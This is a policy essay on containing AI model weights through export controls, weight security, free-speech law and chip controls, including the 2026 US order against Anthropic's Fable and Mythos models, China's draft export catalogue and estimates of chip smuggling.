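Displacement matters only if the hosts that misusers leave supervised them better than the ones they move to. Suppose that 100 people misuse a model through American hosts, which would catch and stop 30 of them and miss 70. If a ban makes 80 of the 100 give up and the other 20 move to servers where nobody will catch them, the ban has reduced misuse. It makes things worse only if more than 70 move. In general, a ban reduces undetected misuse when the share of misusers who persist is smaller than the share the hosts would have missed. Gomes estimates neither share. If hosts barely monitor their customers,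 they miss nearly everyone, so little detection is lost when a ban drives people away. This calculation excludes people who already run the model on their own machines, because nobody was watching them before the ban either.

The example treats all misusers as equally dangerous, which makes the ban look better. Those who persist despite the ban are likely to be the more capable ones, and a host that logged their requests might have been the police's only source of warning.

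Gomes claims less than his paper's title suggests. He accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but says that displacement may cancel the gain if people have no supervised alternative. If a government banned one dangerous model and left dozens of safer ones on sale, most customers would have one. Even then, Gomes expects some displacement among people who set out to evade oversight, and MacCarthy would not deny it.

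MacCarthy and Gomes come closest to agreeing on foreign hosts. MacCarthy regards these as the real gap in enforcement and wants China's help to close it. Gomes cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found in 2024 that public cloud companies had data-centre regions in only 39 countries, and regions with graphics chips in only 30. The United States and China had 49 of the regions with such chips, and all other countries together had 52. An agreement between the two governments would therefore cover almost half of these regions, though not necessarily half of the chips. Many of the remaining countries would have little reason to join. Gomes observes that for states without the hardware to train their own models, open weights are one of the main ways to get AI they control, and such states might see an American ban as an attempt to keep them dependent.

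### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Even if everyone known to hold a dangerous model agreed to delete it, they could not prove that they had. Inspectors can watch a technician erase a drive and then test the result by filling the device's entire memory with random data. If the device can return all of that data, it had no room left for anything else. But the test covers only the devices that inspectors know about, and a copy on another drive leaves no trace on the one they tested.

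Inspectors cannot account for model weights the way they account for nuclear material. Gomes describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency centres its safeguards on measuring how much nuclear material a state has and tracking where it goes. If ten kilograms of plutonium are missing, someone has to explain where they went. This works because nobody can copy plutonium. A laboratory can copy its weights and still have the full original, so inspectors have no total to check.

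Tamper-proof records of every copy would help, if they could be trusted. Barnett doubts that they would be enough, because someone might extract the weights through a side-channel attack, in which the attacker infers what a chip is processing from physical signs such as its power use. He notes that this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the chips are in the developer's own building. A record that starts after training also cannot rule out earlier copies.

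If a developer has shared a model with a few partners instead of posting it publicly, Barnett thinks the authorities might be able to stop it from spreading further. They would know whom to question and could threaten each partner with penalties. But they would find it extremely difficult to verify that no partner had already passed the weights on.

Even if inspectors are confident about each laboratory that held a model, they can be less confident about the whole group, and their confidence falls as the number of laboratories grows. Suppose five laboratories hold a model and inspectors are 95% sure of each one, independently, that it has kept no copy and given none away. The chance that this is true of all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%. With 20 laboratories it is about 36%.

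The holders also have a reason to cheat, because a secret copy of a powerful model becomes more valuable when everyone else has deleted theirs. A government that suspects its rivals of keeping a copy will be tempted to keep its own. Inspectors could catch a cheat by finding a hidden copy or persuading an employee to talk, and the fear of being caught may deter some holders. But failing to find a copy is weak evidence that none exists.

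## Can governments stop weights from being published?

Nobody can prove that every copy of a published model has been deleted, so a government that wants to contain a model has to act while the developer still holds the only copies. Both the United States and China have turned to export controls to do this, because posting a file on the internet also sends it abroad. Neither government is publicly known to have used these controls to stop a developer from publishing weights.

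### How export control applies to a file

Export-control laws require companies to get a licence before sending certain items abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses the licences. As the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the bureau's rules cover physical goods and "technology", meaning the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Emailing such information to a customer in Paris can therefore require a licence, just as shipping machinery there can.

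The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner there, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreigners. If weights were on the control list, a developer in California might need a licence to let an Indian engineer on a temporary visa handle them.

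The bureau usually controls an item by adding it to a public list. It can also send a single company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once and can be secret. In April 2025 the bureau used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The company's filing with the financial regulator was the only public record of the order, according to a July 2026 analysis on Mondaq.

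These tools suit companies that know their customers and can refuse some of them, but a developer who posts weights for anyone to download has no customers to check. An article in Just Security points out that a duty to screen recipients would remove what makes access open, so requiring a licence with that duty would amount to forbidding publication. The question largely does not arise under American export rules, because they do not apply to software that its makers have already made widely available.

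### The American rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration put model weights on the export control list for the first time. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It required developers to get a licence to send the weights to any country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would normally refuse one for countries outside a short list of allies. The bureau also claimed authority over weights that foreign companies trained abroad, if they used data centres built around American chips.

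The rule exempted open weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. The rule might have hindered private transfers, but a developer that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could have published them for everyone without one.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying that it stifled American innovation. According to the Mondaq analysis, the administration only issued a press release and told officials not to enforce the rule, though Rozenshtein and most other commentators describe it as rescinded. The rule's text was still in the federal regulations in July 2026, and the bureau could have revived the controls on closed weights without notice.

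### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, a few days after Anthropic released its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing a licence requirement for foreigners. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company switched off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides gave different reasons for the order. David Sacks, who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could make Fable usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already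 knew about and other public models could also find.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Commerce had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order covered foreigners from every country. It was also unclear what Anthropic exports when someone abroad types a question and gets an answer.

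The weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so although they are the obvious candidate for control, a control on them alone would affect foreign employees who handle them but no customers. Customers receive the models' answers, and Rozenshtein suggests that the bureau might treat an answer as controlled technology if it helped someone carry out a cyberattack. The Harvard essay objects that the letter named the two models but did not specify any type of answer.

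Commerce could also argue that access itself is an export, but the essay calls this a considerable stretch. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it explained that technology is released only when someone reveals it. A Fable user never sees the weights or the code. Commerce might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, but engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules do not treat giving a foreigner that program as a deemed export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law was inadequate.

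When a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, Anthropic had already obeyed it without waiting for a court. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners. On 1 July, 19 days after the order, Fable returned to the public with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. In October, KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reported that the government had lifted the restrictions.

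Because Anthropic still held the weights, the government could act first and correct its mistakes afterwards. If it had mistakenly let a developer publish a model's weights, it could not have undone the release.

The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans. A developer that had verified every user's nationality could have cut off only foreigners, but it would first have had to ask millions of people for identity documents.

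The episode may also have made American models less attractive abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes three announcements that followed within about two weeks. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) promoted GLM-5.2 as available without borders, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three as responses to the order. The marketing may well have been a response, but training a large model takes more than a few days, so work on all three must have begun before the order.

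Their market-share figures have a similar weakness. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, but almost all of that period came before the order. Low prices and good models are a more likely cause, although the order gave foreign customers another reason to switch.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreigners would lock most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff there were born abroad. That is an overestimate, since many of those engineers are presumably citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Even losing a smaller share could hurt a developer, and those excluded might include the people who could repair a dangerous flaw.

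### The American dispute over Chinese weights

An order like the one to Anthropic would have been of little use against Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published six weeks later. Moonshot's staff and management are in China. American officials could pressure its suppliers and the American companies that hosted its model, but they had no direct way to stop the release.

An article on the legal website Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Both measures would have come too late to stop the release.

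The government's complaints were also about how the models were trained, not about their publication. According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), officials had accused Chinese developers of getting access to American models by fraud and of using smuggled chips. Punishing fraud and smuggling may make the next model harder to train, but it gives a developer that trained its model honestly no reason to keep the weights private, however dangerous the model is.

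Some opponents of open weights had economic reasons. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued that open-weight models slow AI development because they discourage investment in frontier models. A company is less likely to recover its training costs if a rival can give away a model nearly as good. This gives closed developers a reason to want restrictions whether or not open models are dangerous, but it is also an argument for open weights among people who want to slow AI development.

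The administration chose a voluntary system for American developers. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a review in which companies could let the government test a model's cyber abilities for 30 days before release. Open-weight models were reportedly exempt, although Tech Policy Press argued that the review should include them. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a test before release is more valuable when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. But ending the exemption would have had a limited effect, because American developers could still have declined the review and Chinese developers would have had little reason to volunteer.

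### China's draft export catalogue

China has its own licensing system for technology exports, based on a catalogue that its ministries revise. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. The draft would prohibit some exports outright, including certain AI tools for writing malicious code and models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Other advanced models would need an export licence.

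A model would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

The tests differ greatly in how many models they cover, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). On 20 October no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP. The closest were at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Four models, including Kimi K3, had at least two trillion parameters. Chinese developers often build very large models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps training compute down. A limit on compute alone would therefore have missed all four.

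Developers could evade the parameter test by building a model with slightly fewer than two trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to evade but much vaguer. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and a model can qualify on popularity, safety or training efficiency as well as overall performance. Officials could probably find some ranking to justify controlling almost any prominent model.

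China's proposed licence requirement for weights would still allow developers to publish them. According to the ministry's description in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, developers who release a model as open source would get automatic licences and could go ahead once they had registered. Technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. Kimi K3's published weights would therefore not need a licence, although a successor of the same size would.

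The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) describes how the draft would treat different ways of taking a controlled model abroad. Online access to a model that runs in China would stay exempt. A company would need a licence to give the weights to a foreign customer to run, even if it kept the intellectual property. Installing the model in the company's own data centre abroad would still count as an export, but it might qualify for an automatic licence.

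The table compares the three measures.

| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 FLOP | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models that meet any of the three tests |
| Giving weights to a foreign customer | Licence, usually refused outside allied countries | Licence | Licence |
| Foreigners using the model online | Not covered | Licence | Not covered |
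| Publishing the weights | Exempt | Did not arise | Automatic licence |
| What happened | Unenforced from May 2025 | Eased from 26 June | Consultation closed 15 November |

China's draft applies controls before weights are published, when they can still prevent the weights from spreading, but it automatically grants licences to nearly everyone who wants to publish. That may change. Once every developer must register a release, officials can see upcoming releases, and they could stop granting licences automatically if a model alarmed them. The registration requirement took effect immediately, before the catalogue was final, and ChinaTalk found no precedent for that in earlier revisions.

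The first results were permissive. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and completed both open releases and licensing for use overseas. Shivam quotes a more cautious analyst, Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who said it was unclear what the quick clearance would mean in practice and thought the new paperwork could delay or prevent deals between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies.

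Some developers became more careful in the weeks that followed. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The draft may have caused these decisions, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason to withhold its best model's weights, since it can then charge everyone who uses the model. ChinaTalk noted an opposite incentive. Because the draft would not apply to weights already published, a developer might hurry to release a large model before the rules became final.

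The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. Lawyers at Akin wrote on 20 November that the list of controlled technologies and the activities that companies had to register were still unsettled.

### Why the developer's country has more power

Before a developer publishes weights, the government of the country where it works can fine it, revoke its permits or arrest its managers. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Other governments can usually act only after publication, when they have to deal with whoever hosts or has copies of the weights.

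A developer could try to escape by moving abroad, but China has pursued a company that did. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had already moved to Singapore when Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, and Chinese regulators had the deal reversed. The interim registration rules now cover any transfer of a technology's ownership or control to a foreign company. Moving a laboratory also takes time, and officials would probably notice its researchers leaving.

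A country has some influence over foreign developers whose models are used there, mostly through the hardware they need. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts foreign data centres from providing large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Chinese developer Moonshot had released major models about six months apart. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with the company who said the gap could grow to more than a year if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. Such a rule may delay a model, but the United States still cannot order the developer to keep the weights private once the model is trained.

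At present, two governments could prevent most publication of frontier weights. The Mondaq analysis cites Stanford's AI Index, which credits American organisations with 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese organisations with 35, and no other country with more than eight. But each government has a reason to wait for the other, because a country that acted alone would give up the benefits of open release and still face its risks. NTIA warns that if other countries able to build such models do not restrict their weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

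China has benefited greatly from open release. Webster lists prestige, customers for Chinese cloud companies and attention that helps startups find investors and staff. Open release also suits companies with too few chips to serve all their users, because other people run the model on their own hardware. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop these releases, because the state already watches the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could lead it to do so. Beijing would then be restricting weights for its own protection, and might not need a promise from Washington first.

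### Are weights speech?

The Chinese government can forbid the publication of weights with little risk that a court will block the order. In the United States, a developer could argue that such an order violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. The best precedents for that argument come from the dispute over encryption in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one in his favour. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. They also objected to a licensing system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no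 review by a court. The full court withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law, but U.S. export rules restricted this. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, because the government had changed them, and sent the case back to a lower court.

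These rulings help a developer only if weights resemble source code. Rozenshtein's 2024 article *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* argues that they do not, because people exchange ideas by reading source code, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a limit on transmitting weights would regulate what the weights do, since they generally express nothing. Courts have upheld restrictions of that type even on source code. In 2001, for example, an appeals court in New York let film studios stop a magazine from posting a program that broke DVD copy protection, although it accepted that the program was speech.

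By contrast, another article in Lawfare argues that large language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If courts agreed, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning that the government must show that it serves a compelling purpose and is no broader than that purpose requires. The article accepts that this claim is contestable and that the government could still regulate AI systems.

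Rozenshtein's view seems more plausible for a bare file of weights, because nobody learns a developer's opinions by reading trillions of numbers. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and a court might give that use some protection. Articles published with a release are clearly speech, so an order forbidding a developer to describe how it trained the model would be much harder to defend than an order to withhold the file.

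American courts also presume that an order forbidding publication in advance, called a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. They prefer that the government let people speak and punish them afterwards if they have broken the law. That approach makes sense when a later penalty can deter or repair the harm, but it works poorly for weights that could help someone start an epidemic, because punishing the publisher does not retrieve the published file.

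Judges have made exceptions to free-speech protections for dangerous information, with mixed success. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, because wrongly allowing publication could not be undone. The order stopped the magazine for about six months, but other people had the information too. A newspaper then published a letter containing much of it, and the government dropped the case.

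The government can reduce the legal risk of licensing the release of weights by designing the system carefully. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any such system should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out the standard protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films. Under the ruling, the board had to decide quickly, a court had to be able to review a refusal promptly, and the board had to prove that the film was unprotected. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant.

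The June letter to Anthropic would do badly by these measures, because it was secret, set no standard that the company could meet, and took effect before any hearing. Commerce would argue that it was regulating exports, not speech, and that an emergency left no time for a hearing. Even so, the *Freedman* protections are compatible with a hard limit, because the developer would have to keep the weights private while the government and then a judge considered the case. This would delay a developer who was wrongly refused by some weeks, but a mistaken decision to allow publication could never be reversed.

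American law might also protect Chinese weights. A 1988 law known as the Berman Amendment, which Congress later extended, prevents the president from using emergency sanctions powers to restrict "informational materials". Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 to block parts of the first attempt to ban TikTok. If weights count as informational materials, Treasury's sanctions could not easily stop Americans from downloading them. As the Harvard essay notes, though, Commerce's export powers come from a different statute, which has no such limit.

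### Can developers keep weights from thieves?

A publication ban also depends on developers keeping their weights secure, and two early leaks show how easily developers can fail to do so. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral AI's early customers leaked a compressed copy of a model that the company had not published. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers, because both companies had given copies to outsiders.

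A developer that shares its weights with nobody is safer, but it still has to protect them from hackers and its own staff. The most detailed public assessment of these threats is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), which lists 38 ways to attack a developer, such as bribing employees and exploiting unknown flaws in software. It describes five levels of security, from one that would stop amateurs to one that would withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. It concludes that no company could yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would probably require help from national-security agencies.

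Companies have improved their defences since then. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It designed them to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state attacks or insiders. No public evidence shows that any developer can now reliably keep its weights from a determined major power.

One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. A million 4-kilobyte answers total 4 gigabytes, while a file the size of Kimi K3 is 390 times as large. If all outgoing traffic had to pass through a 10-megabit-per-second connection, a thief would need about two weeks to copy the file, and the company might notice the steady flow of data. The limit does not stop an employee from copying the weights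 to a drive and carrying it out of the building.

The consequences depend on who steals the weights. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep them secret, because sharing them would give up its advantage. The ban would then have failed against one rival state but still kept the model from the public. A criminal or a protester might post the weights online. The government would then be in the same position as if the developer had published them, except that it could not choose the timing or warn anyone first. A developer that plans a release can alert the organisations most at risk beforehand. Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai did this before publishing GLM-5.3.

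Securing the weights also does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the model's answers. VOA reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 owed its improvements to distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects the later stage of training, when a developer refines an existing model. A copier therefore still needs a capable model to start from, and a great deal of computing power to make one. If the copier succeeds and is free to publish its model, some of the closed model's abilities can become public without the original weights leaking.

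## Why are chips easier to control than files?

The computing power needed to train a large model comes from chips, and nobody can copy a chip the way they copy a file. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. It credits T. Hwang with an early version of the idea in 2018, and later writers, including Barnett, draw on the paper.

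### Four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supplier concentration. They rate a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability and medium on excludability.

Compute is detectable because a large training run normally needs thousands of chips in one place. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore needs about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI. Colossus 2 has a power capacity of nearly a gigawatt, about what a nuclear reactor supplies. Sastry and colleagues accept that someone might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial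 site, though nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when they wrote. Satellite images also do not show which models run inside a building.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip decides who uses it, and a chip busy with one person's work cannot do someone else's. If hackers break into a data centre to run their own programs, the owner can get the chips back by throwing them out, but that does not recover any weights they have copied.

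Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and test how fast they are. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips called TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s. Such counts put a ceiling on what their owners can train. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a large run typically achieves about 40% of that. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds:

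- 30,000 chips would finish it in a little over three months;
- 16 chips, enough to run a 1-terabyte model, would need almost 500 years.

The fourth property is that only a few companies make AI chips and the equipment and parts they require. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips. It prints their finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast memory stacked beside the processor. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips at these few factories considerably more easily than they could find chips that dealers have already sold.

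Huawei's difficulties show how much these suppliers matter. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Barnett adds that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centres. But he warns that even a small share of the world's chips could be enough for a large unmonitored training run, and the total is growing fast.

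### What the January 2026 rule demands

The main test of this argument is the American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China. The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The controls are only a partial test, because their purpose is to hold back one country rather than to stop any particular model. The American government has also changed its position on how many chips China should have.

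In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China some fairly advanced chips in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to the legal analysis website JD Supra. The resulting rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. The bureau used to normally refuse licences for such chips, but it now considers each application on its merits if the chip falls below ceilings on processing performance and memory speed. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies, but the newer Blackwell chips do not.

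The seller must certify that American customers have enough of the chip that exports will not delay their orders, and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from them. It must also certify that the chips are not for military use, and that the amount sent to China, measured in processing power, does not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller claims.

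The buyer has to describe its physical security and explain how it will keep forbidden users from renting the chips over the internet. The seller must give the bureau a list of intended remote users in China, Russia and six other places, including companies with headquarters there.

If the buyer rents out the chips, the seller must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass model weights trained on the chips to any "end user" whom the licence application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this might forbid a Chinese developer from publishing a model that it trained on rented H200s, because anyone could then download it. But the rule does not mention open release, and "end user" may cover only people who use the chips. American officials would also struggle to enforce the condition inside China.

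The rule serves commercial aims as well as security. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its announcement that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. But Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia told investors in its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

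### How many chips reached China illegally

Smugglers supplied many of the chips that Nvidia could not legally sell. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it estimated the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The think tank CNAS (2025) found independent evidence of such a market in 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces.

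The first method depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumed about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for roughly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors say that people connected with the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers, but they explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

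Customs records support this. A separate Epoch AI study found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Honest differences in record-keeping could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The controls may have worked well enough to keep China behind, since the smuggled chips were only about 3% of the world's AI compute. But they would have failed completely as a hard limit. Though many buyers shared the 660,000 H100-equivalents, a single owner with all of them could have carried out more than 20 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

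### Prosecutions and the enforcing agency

American prosecutors had five cases under way against 14 defendants by December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In the largest, the Super Micro case, a co-founder of the company has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while a Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty in November 2026 and agreed to testify if asked. The company is not a defendant. Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in August, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips had entered China.

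In October police arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. He is charged with sending servers worth more than $300 million to China through Malaysia and Singapore, neither of which then required a licence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. If the charge is true, the buyers had about two years to use the chips before the arrest, and a conviction would not recover the hardware.

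The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, is small. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million to cover all the exports it regulates, from chips to aircraft parts. That is less than a tenth of the value of the goods in the Super Micro case alone. It had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia. Some of the leakage is therefore due to weak enforcement, which a government could afford to improve. But the bureau's officers have limited power in foreign countries, so more money would not solve the whole problem.

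### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries. This was generally legal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

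Besides restricting such rentals, the American rule of 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it gives Chinese-owned companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

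By the arithmetic above, 750 H100s working for a year can do about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the computation in a 10^26 FLOP training run. A Chinese company could stay under the limit and still run existing models for many users. To train a very large model, it would have to rent from many separate data centres and combine their work, but the rule counts linked data centres together towards the limit.

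Rented chips are easier to take away than smuggled ones. A data center owner in Malaysia who wants more Nvidia chips can cut off a Chinese customer the same day, but nobody outside China can switch off a server that has already been smuggled in. Whoever holds the chips can therefore deny others the use of them, and a government benefits only if it has some power over the holder.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

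China has far less computing power than the United States. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. The Hudson Institute, which supports tighter controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's.

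The controls did not cause all of this gap. American companies would probably have built more data centres anyway, and when Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted them, as Epoch AI notes. But the controls probably explain much of Huawei's low output, because they withhold the foreign memory and chipmaking machines it lacks.

Chinese developers trained GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 despite the controls. Critics of the controls cite such models as proof that China can manage without American chips. According to Singh, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on social media that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had used banned Blackwell chips for their latest models. If he is right, these models are evidence that the controls leaked, and we can infer little from them about what China could do under tight controls. The claim is unconfirmed,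 and some of the chips may have been in data centres abroad.

### Chips that report their location

A government that knew where every chip was would notice smuggling sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. It describes two methods: inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and leave cameras behind, which needs no new technology, or the chips can confirm their own locations over the internet.

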